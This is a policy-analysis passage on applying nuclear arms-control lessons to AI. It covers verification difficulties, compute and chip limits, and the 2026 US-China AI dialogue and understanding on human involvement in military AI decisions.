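Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many critics of this practice object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They also argue that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the work, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) defend the comparison but concede several of these differences. They add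 that arms control talks are slow, so AI may have advanced before negotiators finish.

Hatz replies that the comparison can help even if the two technologies are very different. Nuclear history gives researchers concepts such as deterrence and cautionary examples of failed policies, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Researchers also learn something useful when they find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. These are good reasons to study nuclear treaties, but they don't show that AI agreements should copy them.

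Fujimoto and Benz argue more directly that the dangers are of similar size, and that no other field has such a long record of hostile great powers agreeing on ways to check each other. They also point out that missile inspectors took physical measurements that any trained expert could confirm, whereas nobody has an equivalent test to show that an AI system is harmless. I think this is the most serious difference between the two cases.

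Counting chips gives inspectors something physical to measure again, and several proposals treat chips as the equivalent of uranium and plutonium. But the amount of plutonium a bomb needs hardly changes from year to year, so a treaty can keep the same plutonium limits for decades, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling.

Nuclear history also suggests that a state that is behind will resist a freeze. According to research cited by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it believed the plan would preserve American dominance. It also refused a missile freeze in 1964 and accepted limits only once it had caught up. Finke puts American AI models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so China could reasonably see a cap as a way to keep it second. But waiting until the two countries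 were equal would make an agreement harder to monitor. In Gan's example, closer rivals have less time to respond to cheating.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

The two governments agreed in September 2026 to talk about AI and to set up a way of contacting each other about incidents. They announced this at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions:

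| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the governments probably used it that way too. But researchers use the word for systems that surpass human intelligence, and the next serious incident may not involve such a system. Neither quoted passage defines an incident. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

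Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

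*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent at more length, and his words contain two different standards. One is that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes. The other is that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which would leave it free to do so in minor ones. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

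The September channel and dialogue are arms control in Schelling and Halperin's broad sense, since rivals are cooperating to reduce a danger, but they do not limit anything. The November understanding would limit behaviour, which is what Vaynman and Volpe recommend for technologies in the dead zone. It requires neither country to give up a system or open a data centre to inspectors, so it avoids the tradeoff between transparency and security. But it would be very hard to verify. A country under attack cannot tell from the strike whether a person approved it, and an officer who approves hundreds of AI recommendations an hour is only formally involved.

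These talks have produced no limit on training or chips. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Such restrictions could give the United States a little more time to respond to a breakout. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. Export restrictions also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which American inspectors would find harder to count than chips whose sales the United States already controls.
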